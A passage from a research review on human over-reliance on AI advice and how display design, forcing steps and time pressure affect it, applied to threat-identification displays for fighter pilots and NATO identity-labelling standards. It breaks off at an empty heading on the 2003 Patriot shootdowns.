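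Overall accuracy did not improve, which suggests that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the published averages imply that people who saw the suggestion at once removed the right ingredient in about (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 72 percent of the meals where the AI was right. The same calculation gives 67 percent for the forcing designs. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes the experiment as reducing reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions.

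Whether such a trade raises accuracy depends on how often the AI is right:

break-even accuracy = gain when the AI is wrong / (gain when it is wrong + loss when it is right)

The break-even AI accuracy here is 19 / (19 + 5), or 79 percent, only slightly above the simulated AI's 75 percent. If the gain and loss stayed the same with an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by 2.6 points. Forcing could still be worthwhile in air combat if the errors it prevents, such as firing on a friendly aircraft, are worse than those it adds.

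The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Adding the confidence percentage to the explanation also made no significant difference, so in this task, telling people the AI was unsure was not enough to make them find its mistakes.

### Who benefited and who disliked it

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that showed the suggestion immediately (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but not as more mentally demanding. Average trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower with forcing, though those differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people tended to perform best with the systems they trusted and liked least, so preference was a poor guide to performance, as it was for the helicopter pilots.

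Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. For the choice of what to remove, forcing cut over-reliance from 77 to 57 percent among high scorers and from 50 to 37 percent among low scorers, though the drop among low scorers was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among high scorers and from about 3 to 6 percent among low scorers.

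The groups differed less than this suggests. The share who removed the right ingredient despite wrong advice rose by 21 percentage points in the high group, the people who enjoy thinking, and by 17 in the low group. The high group seems to have benefited more mainly on the second choice, which was harder. It also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the low group rated both about equally.

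### Radiologists who answered before the AI

Radiology is closer to a pilot's job than meal planning is, because radiologists are experts who interpret ambiguous images. A machine's suggestion can sway them strongly. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

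In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people anchor less on an AI's results if they record their own answers first. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results with each image, and the other eight saw them only after recording their own answers, which they could then revise.

The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding, but the screen added a red triangle only when the figure reached 60 percent. This resembles the rule that turns a fighter's graded evidence into a declared identity. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output at once, the share reporting a finding rose from 20 percent just below the threshold to 48 percent just above it. Among those who answered first, it rose from 25 to 40 percent. The confidence figures on either side of the threshold were almost the same,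 so the increases were largely due to the triangle. In a statistical model, its estimated effect was 24 percentage points for those who saw the output at once and 11 for those who answered first.

The difference came mostly from findings that were not urgent. When the AI flagged one of these, 76 percent of the radiologists who saw its output immediately agreed with it, compared with 65 percent of those who gave their own answer first. For critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 percent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have taken more care over critical findings regardless of the display. Pilots may likewise examine a possible attacker closely even when they don't have to judge it before seeing the AI's label, and rely more on the label for a contact that seems unimportant. However, the analysis by urgency came after the experiment and needs repeating.

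Answering first did not measurably lengthen the task. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate delay.

### The order in which people see the evidence

Earlier experiments had given mixed results on whether people do better when they answer before seeing the advice than when they see it immediately. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which answering first slightly improved predictions, and a similar one of their own in which it made no difference.

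One explanation may be that committing to an answer protects people only if they have something to base it on. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products from their descriptions, then showed them an AI summary of customer reviews and some actual reviews, in either order. People rated each product again after seeing the summary and after seeing the reviews. The summary moved their attitude by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but only 0.4 points when it came after.

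Everyone gave a rating before seeing either source, so answering early was not enough to protect them from the summary's influence. Those who had read the reviews had more evidence to weigh against it. A pilot who designates a contact after only a glance at a radar dot may similarly have little evidence to weigh against the label that follows. The display would need to show sensor evidence good enough to support a judgement before asking for an answer.

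People were also poor at recognising how much the summary influenced them. It influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28 percent of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16 percent. A pilot's assurance that the label made no difference is therefore weak evidence. However, choosing a product for an imaginary friend involves little risk, and the summaries were more one-sided than real ones.

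### Experiments in which forcing failed or disappointed

Later experiments have not consistently reproduced the reduction in over-reliance. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports that requiring physicians to assess a case independently did not improve their oversight of a malfunctioning AI. Its discussion notes that independent assessment may still preserve diagnostic skill, although it makes diagnosis take longer. Pilots could benefit in the same way if they would otherwise stop practising identification, but the experiment did not measure this.

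*AI Watchdog* (2026) compared a plain warning with one that also required a written response. 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for example towards a more expensive, worse-rated hotel. Without any protection, people followed the steering 72 percent of the time. A warning during the conversation reduced this to 54 percent. When the warning also required a written response, the rate was 63 percent, which was not significantly different from either of the other two.

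The experiment shows that extra effort can't be assumed to give extra protection, but with only 30 people in each group, it doesn't show that writing made the warning less effective. Composing a reply may have taken attention away from the advice, though nobody measured attention. For a pilot, a warning to check the transponder could work better than a box asking why the contact is hostile.

*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of a biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies.

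Partial explanations are a gentler form of forcing that gives people some of the AI's reasoning and leaves them to supply the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested them in 2025 in two studies, with 264 and 210 participants. According to *AI Watchdog*, partial explanations reduced over-reliance less than full ones did. Someone given a partial explanation has to work out what is missing before checking the reasoning for mistakes. Hiding evidence to make a pilot think may therefore make a wrong call harder to catch.

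*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that people check advice when they expect the benefit to exceed the effort. A forcing step changes that effort. A designer could instead make checking easier, for example by placing the controller's list of friendly flights beside the label, which would give the pilot less reason to skip the check with or without a forced step.

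The wording of a forcing question can matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested questions that people answered before accepting an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Over-reliance was lowest when the questions concerned the plan's assumptions and highest when they asked "what if", and only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. A question such as "What must be true for this contact to be hostile?" resembles the Navy's list of assumptions and gives the pilot something to check. An open-ended question may lead the pilot to imagine possibilities without testing them.

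### Replacing one anchor with another

The main objection to answering first is that people may defend their own wrong answer. A pilot who has designated a contact as friendly may then explain away the classifier's correct "hostile" label, anchoring on their own first impression instead of on the machine's call.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possible outcomes when a person's first answer and the AI's advice disagree. In a yes-or-no decision, one of them must be right.

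| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

Self-anchoring would make people keep their first answer more often in both rows, which helps in one and harms in the other. Researchers can't measure reliance from cases where the person and the AI agree, and including those cases can distort the results. This probably happened with the 45 percent under-reliance figure in the West Point study, where everyone also answered first.

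The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer revised only about 5 percent of the answers that conflicted with it. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Aircrew who behaved the same way would be less likely to call the controller when another source could help most.

Whether this stubbornness was a mistake depends on who was right, which can be roughly calculated from the percentages Fogliato and colleagues published. The AI was correct on 94 percent of findings. The radiologists who answered first were correct on 90 percent and disagreed with the AI on 11 percent. Because each disagreement had one right answer, the AI must have been right in about 7.5 of the 11 disagreements per 100 findings, and the radiologists in about 3.5.

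| Per 100 findings | AI shown at once | Radiologist answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 3 | 2.5 |
| Rejected correct advice | 6 | 7.5 |
| Total errors | 9 | 10 |

Answering first thus prevented about 0.5 over-reliance errors per 100 findings but added 1.5 under-reliance errors. These estimates are imprecise, because rounding in the published figures could shift an entry by up to 0.75 points, and a different mix of radiologists could account for the rest of the difference. The answers counted as correct were also majority opinions of experts who often disagreed. Still, the pattern fits the objection. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, making them trust themselves more was unlikely to improve their accuracy.

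People seem to anchor more strongly on their own first answer when they are more confident in it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 students find the missing panel in visual patterns. The students answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. In the 206 cases where their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time when their confidence was 1 and 36 percent of the time when it was 5. Each additional point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58.

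Students who rely more on themselves when confident are being sensible if their confidence is justified. But the pattern held after the analysis adjusted for whether the student and the AI were right, so better answers from confident students don't fully explain it. The students' confidence averaged 3.7 out of 5, though only 37 percent of their first answers were correct. When their first answer disagreed with a correct answer from the AI, their final answer was still wrong 38 percent of the time.

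This was an exploratory analysis, and every student answered first. It shows that confident people keep their answers, but it doesn't show that having to state an answer made them do so. They might have resisted the AI just as much after forming an opinion silently.

Experts may resist for similar reasons. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgment. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of conflicting advice. Fighter pilots are also experts with reason to be confident, so they may be more likely than novices to reject an AI's labels, whether wrong or correct.

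### Using the first answer without defending it

Before showing the classifier's label, a display could ask the pilot for something less binding than a verdict. The pilot might record "60 percent hostile" or mark which sensors they have checked, and so have less of a position to defend when the label appears. If the pilot and the classifier disagree, the display could show the evidence that would best settle the question instead of asking the pilot which of them is right. None of these experiments tested such a design on pilots.

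Software could also combine a person's answer with the AI's. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 20 people solved puzzles while seeing the AI's probability for each option. They got 60.5 percent of their answers right, compared with 60 percent for the AI alone. Cohen and colleagues then calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5 percent if software had used the AI's answer whenever its top option had a much higher probability than the next, and the person's answer otherwise.

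They worked out this rule afterwards from the same participants' answers, so it needs to be tested on new data. It still suggests that a person's judgment can be useful even if the person is bad at deciding when to defer. On a threat display, the software could use the rule to decide when to request another check, leaving the decision to fire with the pilot.

### When the step becomes a habit

People can come to complete a forcing step without thinking. If the classifier is usually right and the pilot usually agrees with it, the pilot soon learns that the step rarely changes anything. Pressing "hostile" before the label appears may then become as automatic as accepting the label was. This could be worse than having no step, because the system would record a reflex as an independent judgment that confirms the classifier's call.

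*Who Does What?* notes that some research has found that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. Computer security warnings also lose their effect when repeated. In 2018, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to security warnings over five working days. Attention declined, though it partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps also heeded warnings less over time. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in both experiments.

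The experiments on AI advice were too short to show whether the benefit lasts. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes, and in Cohen and colleagues' experiment where students answered first, they solved at most 16 puzzles. A benefit measured over a few dozen decisions may not last through months of flying. Changing the display's appearance repeatedly to hold attention would also cause problems in a cockpit, because pilots depend on finding things in the same place.

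Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to help. Suppose a classifier makes 80 calls at 95 percent confidence and 20 at 60 percent, and both confidence levels are accurate. It will be wrong on about 4 of the confident calls and 8 of the doubtful ones. If the pilot had to answer first only on the doubtful calls, this would cover about 8 of the 12 mistakes and interrupt one decision in five.

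The remaining 4 mistakes would reach the pilot with high confidence and no forcing step. As with a one-item prediction set, pilots might also learn to treat the missing step as a sign that the call is safe. Adding the step to a few randomly chosen confident calls would make them less likely to learn this. It would also show how often pilots identify such contacts correctly on their own, if someone later establishes what the contacts were. This would be easiest on training flights, where the instructors already know what the contacts are.

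## Experiments under time pressure and the price of a delay

In most experiments on displays and forcing steps, people could take as long as they liked. Fighter pilots can't, and time pressure may change how much people follow a machine's advice as well as how well they judge. Some researchers have therefore varied the time allowed.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of their tissue images, both when the 28 experts worked alone and when they saw the AI's estimate. To count overturned judgments, they treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent tumour cells as the true figure. They took this threshold from clinical practice, where direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least that percentage of tumour cells.

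In 38 of the 560 judgments with AI support, an expert who had been right alone made a wrong judgment after seeing a wrong estimate, which is an automation bias rate of 7 percent. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate was higher among cases in which it was wrong. Automation bias occurred in 19 of the 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 of the 280 without it.

Time pressure strengthened the anchoring effect. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate measure of reliance on the AI rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.54. Each step up a four-level scale of experience lowered reliance by about as much as the countdown raised it. The overturned judgments were also further from the truth with the countdown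 (28 percentage points on average) than without it (19 points), but each group had only 19 cases, so this difference could be due to chance.

Although the AI improved the average estimate and reduced the effect of the countdown, its wrong advice turned 38 correct judgments at the 25 percent threshold into wrong ones, while its correct advice fixed only 29. Errors at a threshold matter for threat displays because a pilot eventually has to make a yes-or-no decision. The AI may not have caused all 38 errors, since the experts made their two estimates at least two weeks apart and might have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway. No group repeated the task without the AI to show how often that happens.

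### Advice before or after one's own answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) asked 316 people online to choose medicines for fictional aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Some people saw the AI's advice at once, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise. Half of the participants worked with a timer and a recommended time of 60 seconds per alien.

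| | No timer: time | No timer: over-reliance | No timer: score | Timer: time | Timer: over-reliance | Timer: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 s | – | 66% | 44 s | – | 51% |
| Advice at once | 76 s | 41% | 77% | 41 s | 59% | 74% |
| Own answer first | 79 s | 36% | 79% | 55 s | 44% | 76% |

Over-reliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people adopted. The score gives half a mark for a second-best medicine. Without a timer, people who answered before seeing the advice took 3 seconds longer than people who saw it at once. With a timer, they took 14 seconds longer, because people who saw the advice at once could save time by accepting it. The two groups' scores with the timer did not differ significantly.

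Seeing the advice at once produced more output under time pressure, about 1.1 marks a minute compared with 0.8. That might suit a doctor with a queue of patients, but a pilot who shoots down a friendly aircraft can't make up for it by identifying more contacts.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people worked with and without the timer in alternate five-minute blocks. Over-reliance on immediate advice did not rise significantly with the timer. People who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it was removed, which may have hidden any effect it had on over-reliance. Pilots who train under constant time pressure might keep accepting labels quickly even when they have time to check them.

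A deadline can also make people follow advice less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and they followed it more when they had longer to make the final decision. Time pressure may therefore make people more likely to keep whichever answer came first, which is the AI's if the label appears at once and the pilot's own if the pilot has to answer before seeing it. However, over-reliance also rose a little under pressure among Swaroop and colleagues' participants who answered first, which doesn't fit this explanation perfectly.

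Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-rays of luggage. An automated aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. People with the aid still mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

Relying on an aid under time pressure can improve performance if the aid is much better than the person. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and performed worse than it did. Under time pressure, they complied with the aid and matched or exceeded its performance. The same compliance would do harm if jamming had made a classifier unreliable.

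### Explanations, overlays and military decisions under a deadline

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) asked people to accept or reject an automated aid's advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. People used the advice more accurately when the display showed more of the aid's reasoning. But they were less accurate with 12 seconds than with 25, and the extra information did not reduce that loss. A pilot with little time may therefore not take in an evidence table that works well in a trial that allowed more time.

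Where the advice appears may matter too. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) tested 32 people on choosing targets quickly, and found more over-reliance when the display drew the AI's advice over the scene than when it used a flat map. People also took longer with the overlay, partly because they spent longer searching before they had any options to compare. In a test of threat labels in a helmet display, total decision time may therefore not show whether a pilot spent the seconds looking for evidence or weighing it.

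In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy decided whether to launch simulated drone strikes. They had 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without AI advice. In the difficult cases, where attacking put civilians or infrastructure at risk and not attacking put allies at risk, they attacked about 60 percent of the time. The study reports no effect of either the deadline or the AI on how often they attacked, though they felt slightly less responsible with 4 seconds and with the AI. It doesn't report how often they followed wrong advice, so the unchanged attack rate is weak evidence about over-reliance.

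### A model of anchoring, and where to spend the seconds

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, model anchoring as a distortion of Bayes' rule. In the model, a person raises each part of the rule to a power before multiplying:

odds = (ratio from own evidence)^α × (ratio from the AI's call)^β × (prior odds)^γ

When all three powers equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. Anchoring on the machine means β is greater than 1, and confirmation bias means γ is greater than 1.

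Suppose that hostile and friendly contacts are equally common. The classifier says "hostile" four times as often for hostile contacts as for friendly ones, while the pilot's own evidence is six times as likely if the contact is friendly. The correct odds that the contact is hostile are 4/6, a probability of 40 percent. A pilot with a β of 1.5 treats the classifier's ratio of 4 as 4^1.5, or 8, which gives odds of 8/6 and a probability of 57 percent. This pilot wrongly concludes that the contact is probably hostile, despite having considered all the evidence.

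One explanation for such overweighting is that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop when more effort no longer seems worthwhile. If so, more time should help. To test this, Rastogi and colleagues had 47 people predict whether students would pass a class, with the AI's prediction on the screen and a limit of 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. To encourage anchoring, they told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate, although only 58 percent of its predictions in the main test were right. In eight cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected these false predictions 48 percent of the time with 10 seconds and 67 percent with 25. In the other cases, participants disagreed with the AI about 10 percent of the time whatever the limit.

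Giving every decision 25 seconds would waste time on calls that are probably right, so Rastogi and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed total. If extra time raises accuracy on low-confidence calls but not on high-confidence ones, moving a second from a confident call to a doubtful one never lowers overall accuracy. The best policy is then to give confident calls the minimum time and doubtful calls the rest. With equal numbers of each, an average of 17.5 seconds per call and a minimum of 10, the doubtful calls get 25 seconds.

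The experiment tested this policy on 479 people, who had three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked. Overall accuracy was between 61 and 62 percent under every way of dividing the time, about the same as for people with no AI. The table shows the cases the policy was meant to improve, where the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

| Condition | Correct when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
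|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 36.4% |
| AI, short and long times at random | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 37.5% |
| The same, with the confidence level shown | 43.8% |

Extra time alone hardly helped. People did better when they also saw that the AI's confidence was low, but the experiment can't separate the effect of this message from that of the extra time, because no group saw the confidence level with equal time. Even with both, they did much worse than people who had the same 25 seconds and never saw the wrong prediction. The low-confidence label and extra time therefore reduced anchoring but did not eliminate it, which is an argument for withholding a doubtful call until the pilot has looked at the evidence.

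### A break-even rule for delay

A check prevents some wrong engagements but gives a real enemy longer to shoot. It is worth making if

Δp × C_wrong > r × t × C_hit

Here Δp is the reduction in the probability of a wrong engagement, and C_wrong is the cost of one. The check takes t seconds, each second adds r to the probability of being hit, and C_hit is the cost of being hit. The longest worthwhile delay is therefore

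t_max = (Δp / r) × (C_wrong / C_hit)

The figures in this calculation are illustrative. If a check cuts the probability of a wrong engagement by 5 percentage points, each second of delay adds 1 point of risk, and a point of either risk is equally harmful, the check can take up to 5 seconds. An object closing at 600 metres per second travels 3 kilometres in that time.

The answer changes with the costs and with the added risk, which depends largely on how early the radar finds the contact.

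| Added risk per second | Wrong engagement half as costly as being hit | Equal costs | Wrong engagement twice as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points (early detection) | 25 s | 50 s | 100 s |
| 1 point | 2.5 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| 5 points (late detection) | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s |

The risk also rises during the delay. Suppose an enemy's missiles become dangerous at 50 kilometres. If the radar finds the contact at 80 kilometres, the pilot has 50 seconds before it reaches that range, and a check during this time adds almost no risk. If the radar finds it at 50 kilometres, the risk starts at once. When r changes quickly, the total risk has to be calculated by adding up the risk in each second instead of using r × t.

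Δp depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In the experiment with student grades, 15 more seconds raised the rejection of false predictions by 19 points, or about 1.3 points per second. If one "hostile" call in five is wrong, the gain across all "hostile" calls is about a quarter of a point per second. If each second also adds 1 point to the risk of being hit, simply looking longer would be worthwhile only if a wrong engagement were at least about four times as bad as being hit.

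A more specific check can do better. Suppose that a call to the controller takes 5 seconds and exposes half of the wrong "hostile" labels, and that one second of delay does as much harm as one percentage point of error. For a label with 70 percent confidence, the call removes 15 points of error, which justifies a delay of up to 15 seconds. At 90 percent confidence it removes 5 points and just breaks even, and at 98 percent it justifies a delay of only 1 second.

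The rule so far leaves out the real enemies that a check leads the pilot to dismiss. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, forcing with the effects found in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment would gain 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 points on the AI's wrong calls and lose 0.8 × 5 = 4 points on its right ones. If a wrong engagement were only as bad as dismissing an enemy, such a step would do more harm than good even if it took no time. If a wrong engagement were twice as bad as dismissing an enemy or being hit, the net gain would be 2 × 3.8 − 4 = 3.6 points, enough to justify a delay of 3.6 seconds.

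Designers can't assume that pilots will do this weighing themselves, but people do respond to the stakes. When Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) made the consequences of mistakes more serious in an uninhabited-vehicle task, participants checked the advice more often and rejected more of the wrong advice.

### Delaying only some decisions

If a check is worth the delay for some contacts but not for others, the display should interrupt the pilot only when the check is likely to be worth it. One way is to interrupt only in a middle band of confidence, which might run from 60 to 90 percent in the controller example. Above 90 percent, errors are too rare to justify the delay, and below 60 percent the display could show "unknown" so that the pilot has no hostile label to accept.

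The main weakness of this design is that a confidently wrong call passes unchecked. Rastogi and colleagues' AI was right on only 70 percent of the cases where it gave its answer a probability of at least 75 percent. Overall, it was right on 60 percent of the 40 cases, and about 6 of its 16 mistakes came with high confidence. People without the AI got just 30 percent of those cases right, which suggests an ordinary second look would have caught few of them. Rastogi and colleagues recommend keeping some minimum checking time for every call, in case the confidence figures are badly calibrated. This precaution is more important in combat because of deception.

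A system can also respond to the user's state instead of the classifier's. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's recommendation, but only when their trust in it was above 8 out of 10. This reduced inappropriate reliance and made their final decisions more accurate. When trust was low, a 10-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not help. Swaroop and colleagues tested hard puzzles under time pressure and found that the half of participants who over-relied most improved their score from 55 to 70 percent when they answered before seeing the AI's advice. The other half did as well with immediate advice and were faster. Over-reliance early in the session predicted over-reliance later, so software could identify whom to slow down. But a person's tendency on one kind of puzzle may not carry over to flying on another day, and a 10-second pause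 at 600 metres per second means 6 kilometres of travel.

Without a timer, participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study over-relied on immediate advice more when they received it only for some puzzles than when they always received it. A display that withholds some threat labels might therefore make pilots rely more on the labels it does show, although the effect did not appear under time pressure.

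Another design collects the pilot's judgment during tracking, before either side can shoot. In the example with detection at 80 kilometres, the pilot could record a view at any point in the first 50 seconds with almost no added risk. But the evidence is usually poorest at long range, so the pilot may commit to a guess and later defend it. Cao and colleagues' result suggests that this is more likely when the pilot has little time to reconsider. The display could reduce this problem by prompting the pilot again when important new evidence arrives. Asking about every distant contact would also distract the pilot from other work, and the pilot cannot give an early judgment on a contact that appears late.

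The display could also drop the check when the aircraft is under attack. The break-even rule supports this, because each second of delay may then add far more risk than the check could remove. But dropping the check removes the protection when the pilot is most hurried and so probably most inclined to anchor on the label. An attack is also weak evidence about the other contacts on the screen. On the *Vincennes*, a rule that dropped every check during the gunboat fight would have included the check on the airliner. It would be safer to drop the check only for a contact that the sensors link to the attack.

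Some interventions take almost no time from a pilot who is already looking at the right information. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 military students protected a convoy in a simulated command centre while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The display highlighted any critical change that a student missed for 3 seconds. Performance improved, and 88 percent of the students did not notice the cues. A threat display could use the same method to highlight a contradictory sensor reading that the pilot has not looked at. However, the tracker shows only where a person looks, not how they interpret the reading.

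Software could also base a highlight or a check on something other than the classifier's confidence. For example, it could require a check when it detects jamming, when two tracks have crossed, or when the reference library has no examples from a similar viewing angle. These triggers would catch some of the confidently wrong calls that a confidence band misses, but not those caused by undetected deception.

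## What fielded and flight-tested systems show the operator

Air forces publish little about what their pilots see. Most public information comes from technical standards, inquiries into shootdowns and manufacturers' announcements. These sources show which techniques designers have chosen and how some systems failed. They can't show whether another display would have worked better, because nobody fought the same engagement with different equipment. The shootdown cases also give no error rate, because inquiries examine the wrong calls and nobody publishes how many right calls the same system made.

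### Labels between friend and hostile

NATO forces already use labels that are loosely graded by likelihood. A NATO (2005) agreement, since replaced by a newer edition, sets the standard identities for exchanging tactical information. They include "friend", "neutral", "unknown" and "hostile", as well as the more tentative "assumed friend" and, on the hostile side, "suspect". Sõnaveeb, an Estonian dictionary portal, defines an "assumed friend" as a contact whose characteristics, behaviour or origin make it a probable friend.

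These labels are easy to overlook if the symbols look too similar. The US Department of Defense symbol standard of 2008, since replaced, let designers colour civilian contacts purple, except that suspect and hostile ones "shall remain red", so colour could not distinguish a suspect civilian aircraft from one labelled hostile. Even with different colours, people in the chemical plant experiments treated most amber alerts like red ones.

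The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-2525D* (2014) has more ways to show doubt. Designers can draw an area of uncertainty where a contact is most likely to be, based on the detecting sensor's accuracy. They can also add a two-character rating beside the symbol. The letter rates reliability from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the number rates credibility from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F means that reliability cannot be judged, and 6 means the same for credibility. A report marked B3 is usually reliable and possibly true.

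A pilot would have to decode "B3", which is not the same as a classifier's confidence that a contact is hostile. The standard has no dedicated field for that confidence, though a 20-character free-text field could hold it. The standard also advises designers to limit clutter by displaying only essential additions. Designers may therefore show uncertainty about identity, but showing the label alone is easiest.

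### How NATO's method produces a label

NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), another standard that a newer edition has replaced, sets out a Bayesian way to combine evidence. Bodenmüller, in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, describes how it works in air-defence and naval systems:

1. The software matches a sensor report to a track. It then looks up how likely that sensor is to make such a report for each kind of object that it can distinguish.
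2. It converts these likelihoods into a common set of classes, such as own, enemy and non-aligned forces, each either civilian or military. Engineers can prepare different conversion values for special conditions, such as a jammed radar.
3. It combines the sources with one another and with the expected mix of forces in the area, which serves as the base rate. The result is a probability for each class.
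4. It uses a table of losses to work out how costly each possible label would be on average, and recommends the one with the lowest expected loss.

The software also flags a contact for conflict when one source rates a class very likely and another rates it very unlikely, or when two sources strongly favour different classes. It similarly compares the combined evidence with the base rate. These tests would catch the disagreement between Farrell's two doctors.

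Bodenmüller notes that a system can show operators both the conflicts and the final probabilities. Software that follows this method therefore already calculates most of what an uncertainty display or a ranked list of identities would need, and its designers only have to decide whether to show it.

Stroscher and Schneider's *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* describes a prototype, installed in a German air-defence control centre, that processed simulated and live data and recommended an identity with an explanation. Live data differed from what the specifications suggested, so the settings needed intensive testing. The paper reports an operational benefit but gives no figures for operators' speed or accuracy. Control-centre staff, unlike pilots, also don't have to fly an aircraft while assessing identities.

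### What the label leaves out

The loss table makes labels useful for deciding how to act but harder to interpret as evidence. For example, the software might choose among three labels for the earlier contact, which is 70 percent likely to be an enemy fighter. The losses below are made up for illustration. Calling an enemy "unknown" or "suspect" results in a larger loss once the contact is close enough to attack.

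| Label | Loss if enemy, far away | Loss if enemy, close | Loss if not enemy | Expected loss, far away | Expected loss, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 5 | 10 | 1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Suspect | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Hostile | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At long range, "suspect" has an expected loss of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7, the lowest of the three. At close range, "hostile" has the lowest expected loss, so the label changes even though the probability is still 70 percent. Bodenmüller's method allows for this by using separate loss tables for peace, for tension, and for contacts that enter a self-defence zone.

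The change may be right, but a pilot who sees "suspect" turn into "hostile" could easily conclude that a sensor has found something new, and become surer of the identity for no reason. With these losses, "hostile" means a probability above 73 percent at long range but only above 57 percent at close range, where the pilot is most likely to fire. Showing the probability beside the label, or noting that the label changed because of distance, would prevent this misunderstanding.

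More information is lost when one aircraft or ship sends its label to another. According to Bodenmüller, tactical data links such as Link 16 pass on only the final identity, so the receiver can't assess what it was based on. A pilot who receives "hostile" from two ships doesn't know whether they used different evidence or the same burst of radar, or whether they applied the same loss table. Bodenmüller would prefer systems to exchange the likelihoods from each source. Stroscher and Schneider point out that each possible sensor output corresponds to a predefined set of likelihoods. A short code could therefore stand for the whole set, so the exchange need not take much capacity.

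### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

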